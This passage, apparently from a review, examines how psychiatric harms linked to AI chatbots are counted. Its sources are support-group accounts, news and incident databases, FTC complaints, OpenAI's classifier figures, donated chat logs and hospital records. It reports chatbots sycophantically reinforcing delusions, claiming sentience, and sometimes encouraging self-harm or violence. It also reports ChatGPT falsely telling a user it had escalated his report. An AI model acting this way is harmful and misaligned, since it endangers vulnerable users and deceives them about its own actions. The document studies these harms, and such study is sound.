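| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% | No |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% | Yes |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% | Yes, as a tick-box |
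| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% | Yes, as a tick-box |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% | No |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% | No |

Some of these gaps probably come from the questions asked. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive, and people tend to mention what a form asks about. It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32% with previous mental illness, compared with 55% among users, is almost certainly too low.

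The form did not ask about insight, though, and the gap there is 38 percentage points. Loss of insight means that a person no longer recognises their beliefs as possibly mistaken or as part of an illness. A man who is certain that he has awakened a conscious machine believes he has made a discovery and sees no harm to report, although his wife does. He may fill in the form only after he begins to doubt the belief, which could be months later. Eight users described having recovered, but none of the relatives described a recovery.

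Morrin and colleagues suggest this explanation, but add that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. The hospital figures are evidence against a difference in severity, since the two groups had nearly the same admission rate and eight involuntary admissions each. But a person can be very ill without going to hospital, so severity may still explain part of the gap.

A reporting system that accepted reports only from users would therefore tend to miss people during a delusional episode. One that relied on relatives would collect little information about the chatbot. Twenty users, but only one relative, said that the chatbot had encouraged harm, most likely because relatives seldom see the conversations. The chats themselves are better evidence of whether chatbots encourage harm. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*,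 describes an analysis of chats that found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs. Both kinds of system may entirely miss people who have lost insight and also cut off their family, and isolation was the most common outcome in the Human Line accounts.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Only 86 of the 185 accounts included the month the harm began. Most of those months fell between April and September 2025, around the time the form opened.

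People mostly report recent trouble, so a form that opened in August 2025 would collect many cases from that spring and summer regardless of any change in the chatbots. It could collect fewer from the autumn, even though it stayed open until February, because people take time to report. Among the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, so somebody who became ill in November might well not have written in before the data ended.

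Growth in ChatGPT use and delays in reporting could together easily produce the observed mid-year peak, even if the risk per user stayed constant. Growth alone could not, because the last quarter should then have had the most new cases. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. If growth was steady, there were about 500 million in May, 650 million in August and 800 million in November. Suppose that, of the cases that would ever be reported, people had reported 60% of those that began in the second and third quarters by the following February, but only 30% of those that began in the fourth. Then for every 300 reports from the second quarter, there would be 390 from the third and 240 from the fourth.

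Publicity probably brought many people to the form, but it should also have prompted reports of episodes from 2023 and 2024, and such reports seem scarce. Publicity also can't explain every case. The press stories about delusional ChatGPT users cited in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) begin on 5 May 2025, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already received similar complaints in March and April, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. One came from a mother in Utah whose son was having what she called a delusional breakdown, and another from a person in Virginia who had stayed awake for over 24 hours, afraid of being assassinated. Cases from before the news were also the best evidence in the Finnish narcolepsy study, but those researchers had a complete count, not just a few complaints selected by a journalist.

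The remaining possibility is that ChatGPT itself became more dangerous. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter users. In the same month, the company let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can hardly explain harm that began in August, but the memory feature stayed. A lawsuit published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) fits this explanation. It alleges that a man used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for nearly two years, until the product changed without warning and drew him into delusions in May 2025. However, the plaintiff's lawyers have an incentive to blame a change in the product, and one case cannot establish a trend.

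If a change to ChatGPT caused the cluster, it should not appear among users of other chatbots. But there are only 86 dates, and perhaps 25 or 30 of them concern other chatbots, so that comparison would be very weak. The cluster is currently poor evidence for a model effect, because delay and growth would have produced much the same shape without one.

### Thirty-six cases in the news

News stories are the other main source of cases. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles in English or French that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query, which gave them 214 articles, and kept 71. Two coders recorded the details of each article, and the team linked articles about the same event, which left 36 cases.

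The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Chung and colleagues interpret this as a period of intense media attention. The dates may instead reflect how Google News ranks its results, since the Psychiatric Times collection cites plenty of earlier articles, including coverage of an October 2024 lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide.

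Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Chung and colleagues sometimes call these 61 articles "cases", but there were only 36 cases. The figures therefore measure news coverage, and a suicide reported by ten outlets counts ten times. The same problem affects their finding that the outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults.

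Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the coded articles, compared with 2% of the Human Line accounts. Neither figure measures how often chatbot users die by suicide, because journalists look for deaths and lawsuits, while a support group attracts people who want support. Lawsuits came up in 42 of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded anything about legal action. A court filing gives a reporter named people, a story and often the chat transcripts, so families who sue are much more likely to appear in the news than families who don't.

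Of the 61 coded articles, 45 mainly blamed the behaviour of the AI system, and eight blamed the company or its design choices. The wording was often cautious, with "alleged" in 33 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five. A drug-safety assessor would be unable to judge most of these cases. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, such as an existing illness, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, and a police or medical document in one.

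### How two databases gather incidents

Two public databases are meant to cover AI harms of every kind, and both rely mainly on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe how each works.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of them, usually after happening to read an article. Human editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident, which the database defines as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. They had recorded 1,460 incidents by the same date.

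The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is largely automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant material. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first report can become a separate incident. Coverage of a suicide may continue for years, through a lawsuit and then a settlement, and each round of coverage can add an entry.

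Mengesha and colleagues count six steps before a case reaches either database. Somebody must notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, record it, and tell a journalist or other source. Whoever runs the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, only one in 64 would be included. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to be included. A psychosis that develops slowly in somebody whose family never thinks about chatbots would probably be missed at the second step.

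### Composite stories and duplicates

Many entries do not describe a single event. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* is one incident in the OECD's monitor, though its summary mentions "dozens of cases". The entry began with a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article about psychiatrists who see a link between chatbots and psychosis. It lists dozens of reports of that article and related stories, mostly in Chinese and Serbian, along with a guide to new ChatGPT features that describes no harm. A language model wrote the explanations of why each article belongs there. One Chinese headline said only that chatbots may be associated with mental illness, but the explanation beneath it refers to systems whose use "has directly or indirectly caused harm".

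The same Wall Street Journal article reached the AI Incident Database through a different source, Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025). That database also has composite entries. Incident 1106, on its *Therapy chatbots* page, combines a man who misused ketamine, a man whom police killed, an arrest for domestic violence and several involuntary commitments. Counting it as one incident understates the number of people affected. Incident 1108 is a complaint in which digital-rights groups accused companies of letting chatbots pose as licensed therapists, and its summary identifies no injured person.

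Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used a language model to find matching entries, then inspected the matches themselves.

| Database | Matching entries, 2024 | Matching entries, 2025 | Individual cases, 2024 | Individual cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 1 | 3 |
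| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The raw count of entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold in a year. Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates from the 77 entries for 2025, which left three individual cases involving four people. An increase from one case to three could easily be due to chance.

The AI Incident Database had a different problem. Its 12 matches for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers had provoked a bad answer, and three composite stories. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry contained, and its totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two of the composite stories. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that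 promote harm. Because of these two entries, the estimated total rose by a factor of at least 5,000, while the number of individual cases rose from two to six.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases still give a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so much goes unreported. This is true for the number of alleged cases once somebody has cleaned the list, but not for cases that chatbots caused, since some of the people might have died or become ill anyway. Mengesha and colleagues also try to estimate harm per conversation, using OpenAI's published figures instead of the incident counts.

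Duplicates are harder to spot across collections, because the details change with each retelling. Psychiatric Times describes a mentally ill man of 35 who believed that his chatbot companion had been "killed", attacked his mother and was shot by police. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes a table of cases drawn from news reports, which lists a man in Florida of the same age and with the same belief who became violent towards his father. The table classifies the case under homicide, although the user was the one who died. Incident 1106 includes what appears to be the same death. Someone who merged the three lists by matching descriptions could count the same man three times.

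Official documents can add to the impression that there is independent evidence of harm. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General lists hospitalisations for psychosis and "other delusional spirals" among the harms of AI products, and it cites news reports in its footnotes. The letter gives these stories official authority but probably adds few new cases.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

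The FTC protects American consumers from fraud and deception, and anyone can send it a complaint. Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT, covering a year up to the summer of 2025. Many concerned subscriptions that people couldn't cancel or websites that imitated ChatGPT. One person reported burning their skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

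Gizmodo published a handful of FTC complaints about mental health or something close to it, with a month, a state and usually an age range. They are among the few chatbot reports dated at the time, but they contain little else that an assessor would need. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She went to the FTC after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI. Her complaint doesn't show what the medication was for, how long he had been ill or what happened next.

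People who don't recognize their own psychosis do sometimes complain, but not about psychosis. A user in North Carolina told the FTC that OpenAI had stolen more than 240 pieces of intellectual property and the user's "soulprint". A clinician might want to ask whether this was a delusion, but nobody could tell from the text alone, and a search for complaints about psychosis would not find this one.

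FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports a later batch of about 200 complaints about several AI companies. The complaints are in Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with law enforcement agencies. The FTC does not respond to each complaint, but uses them to choose investigation targets and warn the public about fraud trends. The file that FedScoop (2025) published shows how hard it would be to count harms automatically. For example, one complaint comes from somebody who lost thousands of dollars to a fake job reviewing hotels, on a website that had "openai" in its address but no other connection to OpenAI.

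Another complaint describes harm from losing access to a model, which most people collecting reports would not think to look for. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, a user reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and said that their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. If people become dependent on chatbots, withdrawing a model could cause adverse events, even if the company withdraws it to make users safer.

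In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and young people. Fortune (2025) sought comment from companies including Meta, Snap and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson would not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any particular AI service.

Journalists have also begun to ask clinicians about these harms. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times. Clinicians can provide diagnoses that relatives can't. But this kind of survey counts clinicians who had something to tell a reporter, and two of them may have treated the same patient.

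### What the collections can establish

These reports amount to a signal as drug regulators define the term. Users and relatives on the Human Line form describe similar beliefs about conscious machines and special missions, and some of the FTC complaints predate the main news coverage. That is enough to justify an investigation, and Morrin and colleagues describe their data only as preliminary signal detection. The accounts are also useful for writing a case definition, because they show which symptoms to ask about and which facts a layperson can report reliably.

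Public collections of chatbot harm reports cannot give a rate, and using them to compare chatbots is risky. Relatives were more likely than users to name ChatGPT (79% of their accounts, against 58%) and also more likely to describe loss of insight. Even if loss of insight were equally common across chatbots within each group, pooling the two groups would produce about 55 accounts of it among the 126 that name ChatGPT and 20 among the other 59. The reporting odds ratio would be about 1.5 solely because relatives wrote a larger share of the accounts naming ChatGPT. That is slightly higher than the ratio that raised suspicion about semaglutide.

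Researchers cannot easily estimate the number of missing cases by capture-recapture, as they did for RotaShield, because they cannot match people between the lists. The Human Line Project removed names before it sent the accounts to London, and the FTC redacts them before it releases complaints. The news collections do include names, but they draw on the same stories, so the overlap between them does not indicate how many cases are missing.

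Following up the most serious reports, as VAERS staff do, would make them far more informative. The Human Line form has a field for the submitter's name, so the group could ask the four people who reported a suicide to share medical records and chat logs with an independent reviewer.

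## What chatbot companies count in their own logs

Chatbot companies hold the conversations and know how many users they have, so they could calculate rates, which can't be done from the public collections. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures so far.

### OpenAI's three percentages

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Platformer multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get the numbers in the last column.

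| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

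Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the total at roughly three million users, the sum of the three rows. That sum counts some people more than once because the categories overlap, as OpenAI had warned in a footnote. The number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

The figures also cover only one week. The total for a year would be 560,000 people if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million if they were different people each week. Nobody can compare the 0.07% with a yearly rate of new psychoses without knowing which total is closer to the truth.

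To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a worrying conversation looks like and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed them, and an automated system then flagged the conversations that seemed to match. A taxonomy is roughly a case definition for text instead of patients. The one for psychosis and mania also covers milder signals such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% refers to "mental health emergencies" and may leave these out. If so, it would not include a man who believes that he and ChatGPT have overturned physics but who still sleeps, goes to work and talks sensibly about everything else.

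OpenAI acknowledges that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. It also says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

OpenAI's later updates have mostly concerned how its models respond. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in difficult tests about suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations, but it gave no new shares of users. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

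### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose that 0.07% of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and ignores 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give any.

| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
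| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flags are correct, or 39%, and the measured rate is 0.16%, more than double the true rate. The classifier wrongly flags only one healthy user in a thousand, but there are more than a thousand healthy users for every user with signs. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to accept some false flags to catch a useful share of the real cases.

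The calculation also works in reverse. If f is the share of healthy users who get a false flag, then

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(sensitivity − f)

OpenAI does not say whether it corrected the 0.07% for false flags. If it did not, the false-positive rate f cannot be more than 0.07%, so the specificity must be at least 99.93%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, the true rate would be about 0.02%. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.067%. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.12%. The published figure is therefore compatible with true rates that differ more than fivefold, depending on error rates that outsiders don't know.

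False flags can also hide a trend. In the case where the true rate is 0.02%, most flags are false, and the number of false flags would stay the same if psychosis became more common. Doubling the true rate would raise the measured rate only from 0.07% to 0.09%, which analysts could easily mistake for the effect of a change in the classifier.

A classifier that judges each message separately will also produce more false flags for heavy users than for light users. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 30,000, a user who sends 30 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, while one who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 3%. Heavy users would then appear to have far more psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Researchers looking for a link between exposure and harm would need to rule this out first.

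A company can estimate how many of its flags are right by having clinicians read a random sample of them. Counting the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the example above, 70 of the 998,371 unflagged users have signs of psychosis or mania, so clinicians would have to read the chats of about 14,000 people to find one. Missed cases may be a problem in practice. Chakarian's article covers a report that ChatGPT's safeguards against teenage suicide had failed to alert parents, although the system could have failed either to detect the risk or to send the alerts.

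### Distress in a chat

Even a correct flag shows only what someone typed. The person may be writing a novel, playing a role or describing a brother's illness, and a classifier can only estimate which from the text. A psychiatrist diagnosing psychosis would examine the patient, ask the family how long the symptoms had lasted and check for drug use.

The flag also doesn't show that the chatbot caused anything, since people who were already ill use ChatGPT too. At the invented background rate used earlier, 20 first psychoses per 100,000 people a year, 800 million users would have 160,000 first psychoses a year even if chatbots were harmless, and many more users would have been ill for longer. It is hard to tell whether 560,000 people with possible signs in a week is more than expected, because the background rate of such signs is unknown. People who don't use chatbots leave no comparable record.

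The logs also don't show what users do after a conversation ends. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, to whom ChatGPT recommended a crisis line before her death. It is unclear whether she contacted it, but her log would count as a success in a test of whether the model refers users to help.

A chat can also do harm without the user sounding distressed, especially if the user is elated. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation. This suggests that companies should look for chatbot messages that endorse delusions, as well as for users in distress.

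When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it to OpenAI through ChatGPT, which falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks was suspicious and pressed it, but other users may well believe they have filed a report when nobody will receive one.

### What other companies have counted

Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, are "affective", a much broader category that includes seeking emotional support, advice or companionship. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 0.07% doesn't show which chatbot has more troubled users, because most affective conversations presumably involve no emergency, and because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users.

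Google had released no comparable data for its chatbot, Gemini, by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Meta and Character.AI do not appear to have released any either. The missing data matter most for Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters designed to be engaging and agreeable. It had only about 45 million monthly users in 2025, but many are teenagers.

Even if every company published a figure, the figures could not be usefully compared unless the companies agreed on definitions. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed to become public. Mental health conversations made up 0.21% of the total when the researchers counted only those in which an identifiable person sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any conversation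 with mental health content. The same classifier scored the same conversations both times, so the 23-fold difference comes entirely from the definition.

McBain and colleagues did publish the accuracy of their classifier. Against 370 conversations that people had coded, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, and 67% of its flags were correct. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations without mental health content, slightly more than the 4.90% of conversations it flagged in total. The specificity must therefore have been higher in the full collection, and the test sample was small enough that it could well have been 97%. Even then, more than half of the flagged conversations could be false flags.

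### An estimate of harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues, who also audited the incident databases, used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. They wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous or just more widely used.

The researchers started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, scaled it up to cover other chatbots using shares of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave about 34 million American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

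To estimate how many of these went badly, they used the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of successive default models. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October onwards.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

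Harm per conversation therefore fell to

1.7/3 ≈ 0.57

of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues print this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but they draw the right conclusion from it.

The 0.57 is only an average of OpenAI's test results, weighted by how many people were using chatbots in each month. Mengesha and colleagues took the 0.15% that OpenAI published for its own users in October 2025 and applied it to every company and to both years. Because it multiplies both harm and exposure, it cancels when one is divided by the other. If the share of users who talked about suicide had been half as large in 2024, exposure would have grown sixfold and harm about 3.3-fold, but the ratio would be the same.

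The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A model that fails 60% of these tests may fail a far smaller share of ordinary conversations about suicide. The totals also count undesired responses as harm, whether or not they hurt anybody.

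Yearly totals also hide the timing. On the same assumptions, and with steady growth in users, there were roughly 600,000 mishandled conversations in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December. By this estimate, harm fell by almost 80% over those five months, even though the yearly total grew by a factor of 1.7. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

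They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. To express their uncertainty, they allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "escalating", in which harm per exposure also rises, received 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" received 31.6%. The two factors are rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little.

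Independent tests support the direction of the trend. In August 2026, Transluce, a group that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of 77 model variants from eight developers, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce also found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, although they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. Simulations can't show how many real users come to harm.

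### Nineteen donated chat logs

Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, previously studied chatbots by sending them test messages. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, the results convinced him that simulations were not enough. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues therefore collected real conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them.

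The researchers recruited participants through an online survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project. They obtained usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The four participants who gave their age were between 30 and 55. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

No team could read that much text closely, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used one of Google's Gemini models to find them. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched those of most human raters 77.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans themselves. The model was almost useless for some kinds of message, such as those in which a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, where the kappa was 0.08.

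For the two most sensitive categories, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged. Of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, 69 expressed them (85%). Of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, 82 did (62%). These logs came from people who had been through a crisis. Real cases should be much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of flags there should be correct. The researchers did not read all the unflagged messages, so nobody knows how many real cases the model missed.

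Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its own. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, Moore and colleagues say in one passage that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, and elsewhere that it did so in a third of cases. The 17% is probably a slip, because their chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

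Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but the messages may also be more common among people who were already attached to the chatbot and would have kept talking anyway.

The study shows in detail what happened in some severe cases, which the short accounts on the Human Line form could not. But Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusions, so their 19 users can't be used to estimate how common such signs are. They also had no comparison group. Perhaps chatbots flatter everyone who talks to them for months, and most of those people come to no harm. To find out, researchers would need equally long logs from people who remained well. The companies already have such logs, but people with nothing to report have little reason to donate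 theirs to researchers.

### Who should see the logs

Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, argues that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu quotes him in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 announcement presents the company's efforts as a success, with 65% to 80% fewer responses falling short of what it wants. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Anka Reuel on company reports about usage: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." OpenAI's figures may still be true. It published numbers that led to alarming headlines, which a company concerned only with its image would have withheld. But OpenAI alone chose the definitions, which week to measure and when to publish, and it can stop publishing if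 the results get worse.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised adverse event data with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline cases, such as worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm, because these might be early warning signs. They also ask companies to publish safety results whatever the outcome.

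The companies' main objection is privacy, which is a serious concern. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a month of intimate conversation may identify the writer even with names removed. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study usage without exposing individuals. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that the tool gives staff no access to raw conversations and reports only broad patterns, never the behaviour of a specific person. This protects users well but rules out much of what drug-safety assessors do. They would want to follow one person's conversations over several months, check whether the delusions began before the heavy use, and ask for medical records.

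Companies already read some conversations for other purposes, despite privacy concerns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check. If employees can read such conversations, it is hard to argue that vetted clinicians never could, although users might reasonably object to both.

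Two arrangements in 2026 gave outsiders limited access. Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users discuss mental health, and used it to make its simulated users more realistic. It has released a privacy-preserving dataset on this usage and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so that others can judge how independent Transluce was.

Anthropic went further by letting outside groups study Claude conversations, in a pilot it believes is the first of its kind. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each chose their own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 using Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic released the aggregate data. It still selected the groups, according to its *Appendix to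 “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

A sample of that size is large enough to study common behaviour but too small to study the rarest harms. If a chatbot caused psychosis in one user in 50,000, and each of the 250,000 conversations came from a different person, one would expect only five of those people to be affected. Their sampled conversations might show no sign of it.

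Companies could ask users what happened to them after their conversations, which more access to logs would not reveal. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about their emotional well-being, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. With users' consent, a company could send a similar survey to a random sample of flagged and unflagged users, asking whether they had since seen a psychiatrist or gone into hospital. The most unwell users would probably be the least likely to reply.

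## Psychiatric records that mention chatbots

Psychiatric records contain diagnoses, treatments, dates, and a known number of patients, which company logs lack. Researchers can search them for every case instead of waiting for reports. But their only information about chatbots is what clinicians happened to write down. Two teams have searched such records, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee.

### Ten million notes in Denmark

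The Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care to a population of about 1.4 million. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more than ten million of the services' clinical notes, covering nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT". They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name.

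The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read them independently, looking for signs that chatbot use had contributed to symptoms, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common consequence was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves, and five used chatbots to fixate on counting calories, which worsened their eating disorders. Others had worse mania, or consulted a chatbot compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

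Chatbot use can be "potentially harmful" without having made a patient worse. A patient who asks ChatGPT about methods of self-injury might have been just as suicidal without it. The research team was also testing Østergaard's 2023 suggestion that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Two people reading the records independently can catch each other's mistakes, but this does little to correct an expectation they share.

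The notes also recorded uses that seemed constructive. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company when they were lonely, and 20 had used them to organise practical tasks. Helpful uses are probably even more under-recorded than harmful ones, because a psychiatrist has little reason to note that a patient plans the week's shopping with ChatGPT. These figures therefore don't show that harm is about as common as benefit. Nobody measured whether the 32 patients got better. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that any therapeutic use needs controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments.

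### Three groups of patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues therefore searched the records of all 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

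The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records using keywords that included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT". This caught more than the Danish search did, but it also brought in irrelevant notes, since doctors use "AI" for aortic insufficiency, a heart condition. The researchers discarded records unrelated to artificial intelligence and those in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups.

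| Group | What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-associated delusions (called "AI psychosis" in the study) | Chatbot use that made psychotic symptoms worse | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Neutral use | Ordinary use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (17.6%) |
| Delusions about AI | AI as part of a delusion, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (28.6%) |

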